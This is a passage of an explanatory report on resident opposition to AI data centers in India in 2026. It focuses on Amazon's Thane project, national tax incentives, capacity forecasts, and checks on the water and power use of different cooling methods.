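# Residents' opposition to AI data centers in India

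## India's plan to host the world's data centers

In 2026, residents of several parts of India were fighting plans for large data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and most online services. One of the most prominent disputes, which Reuters covered on October 9 in a report carried by Arab News, is in Thane, a city next to Mumbai. Amazon is building a data center there on 54 acres, and people in nearby apartment towers want the company to put it somewhere else. The project is part of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's national plan for India to host "the whole world's data".

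Reuters interviewed more than two dozen residents and reviewed official correspondence. Residents feared that Amazon's data center would strain the local power and water supply and that its noise would harm children and the elderly. More than 1,000 people living near the site say the project went ahead without meaningful consultation. Amazon says it will cool the center without water, use a power supply separate from the one serving homes, and limit the noise. A person familiar with the company's planning told Reuters that Amazon was not overly concerned about the protests because government officials had indicated that they would pass.

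Reuters treated this dispute over one site as a test of the whole plan. India currently cannot match the frontier models (the most capable AI systems) of American and Chinese companies, so its government is focusing on AI's physical infrastructure instead. That strategy can work only if companies are able to build data centers, which they often want to do in or near big cities. India has 18 percent of the world's people and 4 percent of its fresh water, and data centers are clustering in cities that are already short of water. Local opposition has slowed such projects before. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, Amazon paused a 2024 proposal for three facilities amid concerns about noise and the distance to homes.

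### Why AI needs more and larger data centers

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. When someone in Pune pays for groceries by phone or asks a chatbot a question, computers in a data center process the request. These computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs a cooling system as well as a large, steady power supply. The industry measures a center's size by the power it can deliver, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW).

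AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Training a large model can use thousands of them for weeks, and running the finished model also requires GPUs for as long as people use it. Sunil Gupta, who runs the Indian data center company Yotta, told Financial Express that GPU equipment has a much higher power density than ordinary computing equipment. Each rack therefore uses more electricity and produces more heat, which the operator has to remove.

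New data center projects in India are already getting larger. In the first half of 2026, the country's seven main markets had 147 data centers with a combined capacity of 1,789 MW, an average of about 12 MW each, according to figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in IANS's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). Google's planned cluster around Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, would have 1 GW on three sites, more than half the capacity of all 147 combined. Hindustan Times' *Mumbai, Hyderabad lead India's shift towards larger data centres* (2026) cites a study by the consultancy Knight Frank, which found that projects above 100 MW made up 33.8 percent of India's development pipeline in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21.4 percent in 2025.

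AI is only one reason for the building boom, and so far it may not be the main one. The consultancy CBRE put total investment commitments since 2021 at about $173 billion and linked just over 15 percent of that to AI, according to IANS's *India's likely to add 200 MW data centre capacity in H2* (2026). Much of the remaining demand comes from cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet), digital payments, video and online shopping.

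### Modi's invitation and the tax holiday

Modi invited the world's data to India in a written interview with the news agency PTI, which ThePrint published as *We invite all of world's data to reside in India* (2026) on February 15, 2026. The AI Impact Summit, a gathering of heads of government and technology executives in New Delhi, opened the next day, and some later accounts say he made the invitation there. Two days after the interview, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters at the summit that India hoped to attract over $200 billion within two years. He said this covered "all five layers of the AI stack", which include much more than data centers, though ThePrint described it as money for data centers.

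The government had been helping the industry for some years by then. In 2022 it added data centers to its Harmonized Master List of infrastructure, as S&P Global notes. The listing puts them in the same category as roads and power plants and makes long-term loans easier to get.

The tax holiday, which the government announced in its February 2026 budget, is the larger concession. According to Business Today (2026), companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon feared that using data centers in India would give them a "taxable presence" there, which could let Indian authorities tax part of what they earn from customers in other countries. The tax holiday removes that risk. Under the finance ministry's budget memorandum, reproduced in TaxHeal's *Exemption to a foreign company on any income arising in India* (2026), a foreign company pays no Indian tax on income that arises from buying the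 services of a qualifying Indian data center. The exemption began with the tax year 2026–27 and lasts until March 31, 2047.

The tax break covers only part of the business. The foreign company must sell to Indian users through an Indian reseller. The reseller and the Indian company that runs the data center both pay tax as usual. The foreign company may not own or operate the physical infrastructure, according to Taxmann's *Finance Bill 2026*, but the Indian operator can be a related company. For related operators, the government proposed a "safe harbor", a profit margin that the tax office accepts without detailed checking. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an official explainer, gives the margin as 15 percent of costs.

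Suppose an American cloud company has an Indian subsidiary that spends $100 million a year running a data center for it. India taxes the $15 million profit that the subsidiary declares, but not the $400 million that the parent earns by selling the center's computing power to customers in Germany and Japan.

The tax holiday originally required the government to notify (officially list) the foreign company. The data center also had to belong to an approved scheme and be notified by the IT ministry. Parliament dropped both requirements in August 2026, according to *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a summary by Joseph (2026) for the research institute PRS. It also opened the holiday to leased data centers, whereas the original terms had required the Indian operator to own the facility. The president signed the bill on August 17, according to Outlook Business (2026), and the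 new terms apply from April 1, 2026.

The bill that the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, passed on August 6 lets the government tighten the terms again by regulation, because a qualifying center must still satisfy "such other conditions as may be prescribed". *Tax Bill proposes easier norms for data centres, incentives for electronics* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that two demanding requirements would probably be dropped: a capacity of almost 750 MW within a set period, and a minimum number of employees. The employee minimum would have been the only part of the scheme that tied the tax holiday directly to jobs.

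### Competition between the states

India had no binding national policy for data centers when the budget came out, so much of the bargaining happens in the states. In *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem*, a white paper from the research groups CEEW and Systemiq, Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues (2026) counted 15 states that had either written a data center policy or used their general IT and industrial policies to attract investors. Only five of the 15 policies contained explicit sustainability provisions. Most of the companies and specialists they consulted considered electricity incentives critical to getting data centers to adopt renewable power.

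That finding rests on 24 interviews and survey responses, none from policymakers, so it mostly reflects the industry's views. Still, states are fairly clearly competing by offering land, power and quick approvals, as Andhra Pradesh did for Google, and a state that asked for more in return would risk losing the project to a neighbor. In October 2026, after the protests near Mumbai and in Visakhapatnam, a junior IT minister announced a national policy but did not say what it contained, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy* (2026).

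### What the companies have promised and how much India has built

Amazon announced $35 billion of AI-driven projects across India in December 2025 (Travelli and K.B., *Data centre surge reaches India as American tech giants invest billions*). Reuters puts Amazon's planned spending on AI infrastructure in the country at $21 billion by 2030. Google committed $15 billion over five years to its data centers in Andhra Pradesh, with the Indian conglomerates Adani and Bharti. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion in December 2025, and by October 2026 Reuters described a four-year plan worth $20.5 billion, mostly for AI data centers.

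Apart from tax, foreign companies have commercial reasons to build data centers in India. Travelli and K.B. report that India accounts for nearly 20 percent of the world's data but only 3 percent of its storage. Until a few years ago, most Indian data sat on servers in Singapore, 2,900 km away, a distance that slows services down. India's central bank also requires companies to store payment data inside the country, and foreign firms expect the government to extend such rules to other kinds of data. The ratings agency Crisil estimates that development costs are around a fifth lower in India than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre capacity expected to increase five-fold by 2030*.

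India's data center capacity has grown quickly from a small base. Tripathi and colleagues put it at about 520 MW in 2020 and almost 1.5 GW in mid-2025. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, gives a lower 2020 figure of about 375 MW, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Cushman & Wakefield reported 1,789 MW and the consultancy Savills 1.8 GW, while a third firm, JLL, counted 1.6 GW in June.

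Forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. The ratings agency CareEdge gives the lowest, 4 GW by the fiscal year ending in March 2030, according to The New Indian Express' *Data centre capacity to grow 4x to 4 gw by FY30*. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie gives the highest, 12 GW, in *India data centre capacity to reach 12 GW by 2030*.

The forecasts differ partly because they start from different figures. CareEdge starts with 1.2 GW in fiscal 2025 and counts capacity in colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other companies. Wood Mackenzie starts with 2.2 GW in 2025. If Wood Mackenzie's starting figure grew only as fast as CareEdge's, India would reach about 7.3 GW.

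The rest comes from AI-dedicated capacity, which Wood Mackenzie expects to rise from 275 MW to 6,546 MW, more than half of its total for 2030. It expects all other capacity to grow 2.8-fold, less than the 3.3-fold growth CareEdge expects overall. The forecasts therefore differ mainly over whether companies will build several gigawatts of AI computing in India in five years.

Forecasts also depend on how much of the pipeline the forecaster expects to be built. Cushman & Wakefield expected another 3,860 MW by 2030, which would bring the main markets to about 5.6 GW, but by mid-2026 builders had started work on only 509 MW of that. Earlier in the year, the firm counted more than 10.5 GW at the "land stage", the earliest stage, according to Outlook Business' *AI and Cloud Demand Drive India to Second Spot in Asia Pacific*. Many of those projects may never get past that stage.

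Crisil's forecast of November 3, 2026, one of the most recent, falls in the middle at around 7.5 GW by March 2030. Crisil expects nearly three-quarters of the new capacity to go to Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad. Even on CareEdge's figures, India would have to more than double its present capacity within four years.

### The argument over jobs and AI

Modi's case for the plan is partly historical. In the PTI interview he argued that colonial rule made India miss the Industrial Revolution and that neglect by its first independent governments made it miss a later wave of manufacturing. This time, he said, the country should lead. AI needs computing power, so building data centers now lays the foundations for Indian AI companies. According to the Press Information Bureau, data centers made up more than a fifth of the value of greenfield projects worldwide in 2025, and India has nearly $70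 billion of investment underway and another $90 billion in announced projects. Other countries are competing for this investment.

TK Arun argues in *Beyond the Data Centre Boom* that storing foreign data in India is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing Indian AI. He has a point, at least about the tax holiday, which rewards foreign companies for serving the world from India without requiring them to do research or provide access for Indian developers. A separate program, the IndiaAI Mission, does address access. The government launched it in 2024 with $1.2 billion, and S&P Global reports that it offers GPU time for as little as $1.36 an hour. Arun's objection also doesn't weaken the argument for keeping Indians' own data in the country, because that argument would hold even if no foreign customers used Indian servers.

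The government's case for data centers is weakest on jobs. Modi promised "a massive number of jobs for our youth". In June 2026 Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, called this claim extremely misleading, because a very large center needs "just a few dozen" technicians and engineers once it is running. *Lessons For India As Local Activism Challenges Data Centre Boom In US* (Rajendran, 2026) cites a legislative audit in Virginia which found that a data center might employ 1,500 people during construction and about 50 afterwards.

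The biggest Indian projects would probably create more than a few dozen permanent jobs. Deeksha Vanguru, a campaigner against Google's plans, cited official clearance documents that indicate about 1,700 permanent jobs at the three sites around Visakhapatnam, according to Hindustan Times' *Protests in Visakhapatnam, Thane against mega data centres over water, public resources*. The investment is $15 billion, or nearly $9 million per job. If the roughly 6 GW that Crisil expects by 2030 employed as many people per gigawatt, it would create about 10,000 permanent jobs in a country of 1.4 billion people.

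This rough estimate leaves out construction workers, suppliers and any businesses that cheap computing power makes possible. Those indirect jobs may well outnumber the direct ones, but they could be far from the data center, while the building, its generators and its demand for land affect the people living nearby.

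## How much water and electricity a data center uses

A data center's neighbors hear very different figures for how much water it will use, and the figures are hard to judge without knowing how the building is cooled. Almost all the electricity it uses becomes heat, which the cooling system must constantly move outdoors, either by evaporating water or by blowing air over hot pipes. Evaporation uses up water, while cooling with air alone usually takes more electricity.

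### How the heat leaves the building

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how heat leaves a data center through as many as three loops. In a conventional large center, fans blow cool air through the racks of computers, and the air carries their heat to a second loop, filled with water. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat from that water to a third loop, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower. There, warm water is sprayed through moving air. Some of it evaporates, taking heat with it, and the rest flows back to collect more.

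Direct-to-chip cooling replaces the air in the first loop with liquid, which flows through metal plates attached to the hottest chips. The liquid circulates in sealed pipes, so companies can accurately call the system "closed-loop". But the heat still has to leave the building, and the loop can pass it to an outdoor cooling tower that evaporates water all day.

Even a closed outdoor loop can use water. Some cooling towers keep their liquid in sealed pipes and spray water over the outside, and some "dry" coolers add a water spray in hot weather. A truly dry cooler, like a car radiator, uses fans to push outside air over pipes full of hot liquid, and nothing evaporates. Apart from occasional flushing, such a system needs water only when the operator first fills the pipes. Masanet estimates that this first fill takes between 468,000 and 1.5 million liters for the chilled-water loop of a 100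 MW center. A center of that size with cooling towers could evaporate more than that in half a day.

People therefore can't tell much about a project's water use from the term "closed-loop." More useful questions are what equipment stands outside the building and whether it ever evaporates water.

### Why dry cooling costs more electricity in hot weather

As a rule of thumb, a dry cooler can cool a liquid only to about 5 °C above the outside air temperature. If the computers need coolant at 30 °C, a common setting, the dry cooler is enough on its own only when the air is below about 25 °C. In Mumbai the air is warmer than that for most of the year, so a chiller has to help, and its compressor uses a lot of electricity. Evaporation has an advantage here because it can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air.

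Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, measured this advantage by simulating liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities worldwide. In every climate zone, the centers could run without chillers practically all year with coolant at 33 °C if they used evaporative cooling, or at 49 °C if they used dry cooling.

Nvidia's new Vera Rubin AI chips accept cooling water at up to 45 °C, so a dry cooler could serve them without a chiller until the air reached about 40 °C. That would be enough for nearly all of the year in a coastal city like Mumbai, though not for the worst heat waves inland. However, servers use more power when their coolant is warmer, which cancels part of the saving from not running a chiller, and ordinary cloud computing, still much of India's demand, often runs on air-cooled racks that need lower temperatures.

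Estimates of the extra electricity needed for dry cooling vary a lot. *Tech Thirst*, an analysis by Le and Selvaraju for the consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that dry cooling saves about 2.15 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) the computers use, but uses another 0.30 to 0.74 kWh of electricity. For computers drawing 100 MW, that is an extra 30 to 74 MW.

Amazon's own figures suggest a smaller increase in electricity use from cooling without water. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reports power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. AWS's *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.40 in Mumbai for 2025, so cooling and other overheads added 40 percent to the computers' electricity use. Amazon says that none of its operating data centers in India use water for cooling.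 In Jakarta, which is also hot, AWS (2026) reports a PUE of 1.29 and 2.85 liters of water per kWh. The Mumbai centers therefore used only 0.11 kWh more for each kWh their computers used. This comparison is based on centers in operation, but it is rough because the buildings may differ in age and design as well as in cooling.

A data center's extra demand for electricity is highest on the hottest afternoons, when households are also running their air conditioners. Amazon plans to cool some of its newest centers in Mumbai and Hyderabad with recycled sewage, and says this will leave more grid power for others. Recycled sewage spares drinking water, but nobody else can use the water that evaporates.

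### A rule of thumb for water

Basic physics gives a good estimate of how much water a cooling tower needs. Evaporating one liter of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing one kWh (3.6 megajoules) takes about 1.5 liters. A data center that gives off 1 MW of heat around the clock produces 24,000 kWh of heat a day and evaporates about 36,000 liters. At 1 GW, it would evaporate 36 million liters a day (MLD). That is about 13 billion liters a year, or 0.46 TMC (thousand million cubic feet, the unit that Indian officials use for reservoirs).

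The tower also needs water for flushing. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, which would eventually clog and corrode the equipment, so operators drain some of the water and replace it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Water Efficiency Management Guide* (2017) shows that flushing uses a quarter as much water as evaporation if the operator lets the minerals reach five times their original concentration, and a third as much at four times. With flushing included, the 1 GW center would need 45 to 48 MLD. That is about as much as 340,000 people use at home, based on the Indian government's planning figure of 135 liters per person per day.

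Many towers need more than that because they flush at only two to four times the original concentration, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10*. At two times, flushing doubles the water needed. The flushed water goes to a sewer or treatment plant and may be reusable, but the city still has to supply it first.

The rule assumes that the center runs at full load and that all of its heat leaves through evaporation. Few centers run at full load all the time, and in cool weather some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water. On the other hand, developers often state the capacity of the computers alone, which leaves out the heat that the chillers add.

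The EPA's figure for evaporation is higher, at 1.8 gallons per ton-hour of cooling, or 1.9 liters per kWh, probably because it includes the chillers' heat. Engineers conventionally assume that a chiller adds a quarter to the heat that the tower has to remove, and adding a quarter to 1.5 liters gives 1.9. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, water use ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kWh of computing, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature, and was highest in hot, dry places.

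A data center's water use can peak well above its annual average. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, puts cooling towers' peak-day water use at about 2.2 times the average. In much of India, the hottest weeks come just before the monsoon, when reservoirs are low.

### Checking the figures that people quote

Published figures for evaporative cooling differ about ninefold. The research group CEEW says a typical 100 MW center uses around 800,000 liters of water a day. The American research institute EPRI gives nearly the same rate, at 340,000 gallons a day for 150 MW. S&P Global cites a figure from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, of 25.5 million liters a year per megawatt, or about 7 million liters a day for a 100 MW center. Ravi Kumar Etamsetti, who runs the company TierX Data Center Solutions, told Financial Express that a 1 GW center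 with water-cooled chillers could use 67.2 million liters a day, and that liquid cooling with dry coolers would reduce this to 4.8 million.

| Estimate | Liters per MW per day | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, evaporation only | 36,000 | 1.5 |
| Rule of thumb, with flushing | 45,000–48,000 | 1.9–2.0 |
| CEEW, evaporative cooling | 8,000 | 0.3 |
| EPRI, large center | 8,600 | 0.4 |
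| Uptime Institute, via S&P Global | 70,000 | 2.9 |
| Etamsetti, water-cooled chillers | 67,200 | 2.8 |
| Etamsetti, dry coolers | 4,800 | 0.2 |

The two high figures are realistic for an older design. According to the EPA's table, a cooling tower that serves chillers and flushes its water when minerals reach three times their original concentration would use 2.9 liters per kWh. The two low figures are too low for a fully loaded center that relies on evaporative cooling all year in India. They would make sense for a center that is partly empty or evaporates water only on hot days.

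The rule can also help check claims that a center uses very little water. *India's digital thirst*, in Down To Earth, estimated that Yotta's 30 MW center in Greater Noida, near Delhi, uses 780 million liters a year, based on 26 million liters per megawatt. (The article's daily figure, about 219,700 liters, is ten times too low.) Yotta says it uses a different technology and needs only 6 million liters a year for cooling. Evaporating that much water removes about 4 million kWh of heat, while 30 MW of computers running at full load for a year produce over 260 million. Yotta's figure is possible only if nearly all the heat leaves without evaporation or if most of the capacity is idle. Data on the center's electricity use would help show which explanation is right.

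Outsiders rarely get detailed data on a data center's water and electricity use. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), which uses India as a design case, notes that sufficiently detailed operating data is not publicly available. The broadcaster DW reported that there is no official estimate of data centers' water use around Delhi. AWS, which discloses more than most, withdrew 384 million liters of water in Mumbai in 2025, about a million liters a day. Amazon says its sites need very little drinking water for staff and may use some water for landscaping, but its fact sheet does not specify what the 384 million liters were for.

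### The national figure of 150 billion liters

India's data centers used about 150 billion liters of water in 2025 and will use more than double that by 2030, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News. This estimate, the most widely quoted for the country, comes from the market research firm Mordor Intelligence. CEEW also gives 150 billion liters, but for 2024.

This figure is far too high to count only water used for cooling. Financial Express cites an estimate by World Energy Council India that India's data centers used 9 to 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in the fiscal year to March 2025. Dividing the water by the electricity gives at least 15 liters per kWh, ten times what evaporative cooling could use. S&P Global's higher estimate of 13 TWh in 2024 still gives 11.5 liters per kWh.

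The figure might include the water that power stations use, since most stations that burn fuel need cooling and may evaporate water to get it. But in Masanet's review, power stations consume less than 5 liters per kWh. Even if every Indian data center used the most water-intensive design in the table, cooling and power stations together would consume less than 8 liters per kWh, or about 80 billion liters in total.

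Hydropower is the exception, because one American dataset puts its water use at either 4.32 or 84 liters per kWh, depending on how much reservoir evaporation the researcher attributes to electricity. Counting all the water that power stations withdraw, including what they return to the river, can also give more than 200 liters per kWh. An unusual accounting method could therefore produce 150 billion liters, but there is no sign that Mordor Intelligence used one. The categories in its *Europe Data Center Water Consumption Market Forecast to 2031* (2026) cover water sources, types of center, cooling and water treatment, but not power stations.

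A high estimate of the industry's size may explain part of the gap. Mordor Intelligence's *India Data Center* (2026) puts India's capacity in 2025 at 4.48 GW, about three times other firms' figures. An earlier edition gave 3.31 GW for the same year. But even with 4.48 GW running at full load all year, data centers would have to use 3.8 liters of water per kWh to reach 150 billion liters.

The firm's estimate that Europe's data centers used 820 billion liters of water in 2025 also looks too high, because Le and Selvaraju put direct cooling use for the whole world at 222 billion. The firm's figure for India alone would be two-thirds of that global total, though India has only a small fraction of the world's data centers.

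The figure of 150 billion liters is inconsistent with the electricity data, so it isn't reliable evidence for either side. If all of India's data centers had used cooling towers, 10 TWh of electricity would imply roughly 15 to 29 billion liters of water a year. The real amount is probably lower, because some centers, including Amazon's, use air-cooled chillers. But a lower national total doesn't settle local disputes, since a single 1 GW center with cooling towers could still need over 45 million liters a day from one city's supply.

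### What "high water stress" means

Reuters also quoted an S&P Global estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Indian data centers could face high water stress this decade. The figure comes from Laudisio, Cotran and colleagues at S&P Global Ratings, who matched 9,055 data centers worldwide with projections for the surrounding river basins. Water stress here is the ratio of total demand for water, including from farms and homes, to the renewable supply. They scored it from 1 to 100 and counted 40 or more as high. Worldwide, 43 percent of data centers were in areas of high water stress. They gave a single range of 60 to 80 percent for India and Australia, and the average score for Indian centers was 62.

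The estimate is based on where data centers are and doesn't measure how much water they use, so a center with dry coolers counts the same as a neighboring one with cooling towers. It does support the residents' argument that companies are building in places where people already compete for water. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reaches a similar result for two of the main hubs, scoring water stress at 4.0 in Mumbai and 4.5 in Chennai. India's average is 3.05, which already counts as high on the paper's scale.

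Le and Selvaraju consider both where data centers are and how much water they use, and name Jamnagar, in Gujarat, and Thane among the most exposed areas in the world. They estimate that requiring data centers in highly water-stressed regions to use the least water-intensive cooling would cut their water consumption by 45 percent.

### Water used at power stations

Dry cooling moves some of the water use to power stations, because the center needs more electricity. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (2026) modeled this for the US state of Michigan, hour by hour and plant by plant. Air-cooled centers used nearly half as much water in total as evaporative ones, but about a third more at power stations. Some of that extra use was in river basins far from any data center, so a report on the building alone would not include it.

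The balance could be different in India, where coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity and dry cooling needs more electricity because of the heat. If dry cooling uses an extra 0.11 kWh for each kWh of computing, as Amazon's figures imply, power stations would use at most about half a liter more water, far less than a cooling tower uses. At the top of Le and Selvaraju's range, 0.74 kWh, the外 extra water could reach 3.7 liters and cancel the saving, but only in the worst case, with the type of power station that uses the most water. Dry cooling probably saves water overall and certainly saves it in the city where the data center is, though people near the power station may have less.

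### What a dedicated power connection protects

S&P Global estimates that data centers used 0.8 percent of India's electricity in 2024 and expects them to use 2.6 percent, or 57 TWh, by 2030. Their share of local demand can be much larger. A 1 GW center running at full load would draw the equivalent of more than a fifth of Mumbai's peak demand, which *Mumbai's Data Center Dreams Run on Coal and Inequality* (Sushmita, 2025) puts at close to 4,500 MW. Over a year, the center would use 8.8 TWh, almost as much as all of India's data centers used in fiscal 2025.

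Companies often answer that they will have their own connection. Amazon says that, "wherever possible" in India, it draws power from a dedicated extra-high-voltage substation rather than from the local grid that serves residents. Electricity travels from power stations over high-voltage transmission lines to local substations, which reduce the voltage and send it through neighborhood cables and transformers to homes. Connecting a data center to the transmission grid prevents one kind of problem, because the data center bypasses the neighborhood equipment and so can't overload it.

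But the data center and the homes still depend on the same power stations and transmission lines. The power analyst Ashok Pendse told Sushmita that Mumbai generates only about 1,800 MW itself and brings in the rest. A separate substation doesn't generate electricity, so if the lines into the city are full or power stations can't meet demand, households could face outages or more expensive power unless the utility adds supply or the data center switches to its own generators. A contract with a wind or solar farm adds supply over the year, but the farm may produce little on a still night, when the data center needs just as much power.

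An Indian utility can charge a large customer, such as a data center, for the line and equipment that connect it. When the utility strengthens the shared grid, it generally recovers the cost through rates that a state regulator approves, so other customers pay part of it. A large customer that buys power day and night can lower everyone's rates by spreading fixed costs over more sales, but rates can rise if the utility builds for expected demand that never occurs.

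State incentives reduce what data centers pay for electricity. S&P Global reports that Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, charges them the industrial rate, which is about 40 percent below the commercial rate. Tamil Nadu waives 40 to 50 percent of the cross-subsidy surcharge for businesses that buy renewable power. Large customers pay this surcharge when they buy electricity from a supplier other than the local utility. It replaces money that would have helped keep rates low for households and farmers.

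New transmission lines also take two to three times as long to build as new wind and solar farms, and disputes over permits and land delay them further. A utility that expects a shortage in the meantime has a reason to keep its old power stations running.

### Data centers and the Dahanu coal plant

Adani Electricity, one of Mumbai's main power distributors, gets electricity from a 500 MW coal plant at Dahanu, around 100 km from the city. Sushmita reports that when the company asked for the plant to help supply power around the clock, it presented a forecast that demand would rise from about 50 MW in 2022–23 to 638 MW by 2027. Proposed data centers accounted for 354 MW of the increase. These figures presumably cover only new demand, since the city's total is far larger.

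The 354 MW is about 70 percent of the plant's capacity, so the data centers were a large part of the argument. But the figure was a forecast for centers that did not yet exist, made by a company with an interest in the outcome. Sushmita's article probably also includes planned projects, since it puts Mumbai's data centers at more than 4 GW in early 2025, when most firms counted less than 2 GW in all of India.

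Farmers in Dahanu were protesting over the plant's pollution. They blame its ash for damaging their chikoo, a local fruit crop, and feared that Adani would remove the unit that filters sulfur dioxide from the smoke. In July 2025 the environment ministry exempted about 78 percent of India's thermal power plants from installing such units. The Supreme Court had ordered the one at Dahanu, and the local activist Pheroza Tafti says Adani would have to go back to the court before removing it.

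## Thane: how residents came to oppose Amazon's data center

Amazon is building its Thane data center on the site of an old chemical works. People in the surrounding villages at first hoped the company would replace some of the jobs they had lost when the works closed. They began to object after learning how large the data center would be. By the time they organized, in June 2026, Amazon had owned the land for more than three and a half years and had already replanted trees there to make room for the buildings.

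### The site and its neighbors

The land is at Balkum Pada, in the Majiwada area of Thane. The property developer Kalpataru bought nearly 70 acres there from Clariant Chemicals and its subsidiary Color Chem, in two deals in 2004 and 2010, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon’s data center unit has acquired a land parcel in Thane district*. It paid about Rs 300 crore ($36 million at 2022 exchange rates). In October 2022 a Kalpataru subsidiary sold most of the land to Amazon's data center unit for Rs 1,870 crore (about $227 million). Construction World's *Amazon Data Services buys Kalpataru's 54-acre plot for Rs 18.7 billion* puts the plot at 54 acres, though other accounts range from 53 to 60. Amazon paid roughly eight times as much per acre as Kalpataru had. It also paid stamp duty, a tax on property sales, of Rs 130 crore, a record for a single transaction. Kalpataru is building an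 upmarket housing project, Paramount, on part of the land it kept.

Apartment towers, small villages and at least eight schools and hospitals surround the site, according to The Indian Express' *The rise against data centres*. Lodha Luxuria, an apartment complex with around 3,000 flats, shares a boundary wall with the site. Anuradha Rode, the complex's secretary, says the data center will be 40 meters from residents' bedroom windows.

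This location is unusual for the Mumbai region, which has at least 76 data centers. An official from the region told The Indian Express that most of those in Mumbai and neighboring Navi Mumbai are in existing industrial complexes with hardly any homes around them. The official added that the Thane site would need extra precautions because it is near a residential area. This supports the residents' main argument that Amazon should build in an industrial zone or technology park instead.

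The site already had an industrial history as a chemical works. Rohidas Patil, a farmer whose home is next to the boundary wall, said that the works closed over health concerns and that thousands of people lost their income. Since then, the area around the site has filled with homes, some of them on the chemical company's former land.

### What Amazon published and what residents knew

A week after Amazon bought the land, W.Media's trade article *AWS Acquires Land In Thane For Building Data Center* (2022) reported that the site would probably be used for a data center and that housing complexes and malls surrounded it. Few people in Balkum are likely to have read it. Patil said that villagers knew only that an "Amazon centre" was coming, and that they found out in 2025 that it would be a hyperscale data center.

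In August 2025, Amazon told the state government that the center would need 125,000 liters of water a day, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Defends Balkum Hyperscale Data Centre As Thanekars Demand Its Relocation* (2026). According to the environmental impact assessment, a study of the project's likely effects, the center will use 422 MW of power and have 193 backup diesel generators. Rode said that, according to the company's own reports, the buildings could be 42 meters high.

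The center would be one of India's largest. If the 422 MW includes cooling, and the center is about as efficient as Amazon's existing ones in Mumbai, the computers would draw around 300 MW, about 25 times the capacity of the average data center in India's main markets. NDTV's *Protests Erupt Over Amazon's Rs 45,000-Crore Thane Data Centre* puts the investment at roughly $5 billion.

Amazon says the EIA report has been on PARIVESH, the national government's website for environmental approvals, since the day the company applied for clearance. It also says English and local-language newspapers carried a notice of the approval, as the permit required. Its public statement on the project gives no date for the application or the approval.

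The Thane Municipal Corporation, which runs the city, gave Amazon a separate permit to cut down 239 trees and replant another 77, and approved the planting of 2,209 new ones in compensation. Amazon sent the city a report on the replanted and new trees on May 27, 2026. The city also approved 10,000 liters of drinking water a day for staff.

Residents nevertheless complained that they had not seen any assessment. *Save Thane from Amazon Data Centre*, an online petition that residents started on June 21, 2026, objected to the "apparent absence of a publicly known" EIA before work began. If Amazon's account is right, the report was already online by then, and residents were quoting figures from it by July. But a report on a government website is useful only to people who know to look for it, and a notice of approval comes too late for residents to influence the decision. Amazon may well have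 met every legal requirement to publish its plans without discussing them with nearby residents.

### How the campaign began

The main residents' group, Wake Up Thanekar ("Thanekar" means someone from Thane), started with a broader complaint about the city's development. Its organizers, among them Dayanand Nene and Rajesh Kadam, told a press conference in June that unchecked construction was ruining Thane. Dodmani (2026) reports in *'We Are Genuinely Working to Raise Issues...'* that they launched the group because the city was carrying out large projects without public transparency. They called it strictly non-partisan and said its supporters came from every party.

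Hindustan Times reports that residents campaigned against Amazon because they had learned that data centers count as "essential services" and feared that Amazon would get water and electricity ahead of them in a shortage. Thane is already short of about 31 million liters of drinking water a day, and many housing complexes buy water from tanker trucks.

However, the term may mean less than residents feared. Indian laws on essential services mainly let governments ban strikes to keep those services running. Being listed as an essential service doesn't by itself entitle a company to water or power that would otherwise go to homes. That priority would have to come from another rule or from Amazon's supply contracts. Residents therefore had good reason to request a copy of the water supply agreement between Amazon and the city, which could show whether their fear was justified.

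Opposition politicians took up the water issue at about the same time. On June 19, Jitendra Awhad, a state legislator from the Nationalist Congress Party (Sharadchandra Pawar), or NCP (SP), said that a city short of 30 million liters a day could not spare 12 million for a data center, according to PSU Watch's *NCP (SP) opposes data centre project in Thane*. The petition made a similar argument two days later, although it acknowledged that the water would be recycled. It asked the authorities to stop the work until they had examined all environmental and public welfare concerns.

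### Trees, 22 questions and a human chain

Naresh Mhaske, Thane's member of the national parliament, was the first politician to file a formal request with the city demanding an immediate stop to construction. His party, the Shiv Sena, governs Maharashtra in coalition with Modi's party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Mhaske accused Amazon of cutting down more trees than its permit allowed. Sayyed (2026), in *Thane*, reports that Amazon rejected this on July 8, saying that all the felling complied with a valid city permit and that it was planting native trees to replace those it removed.

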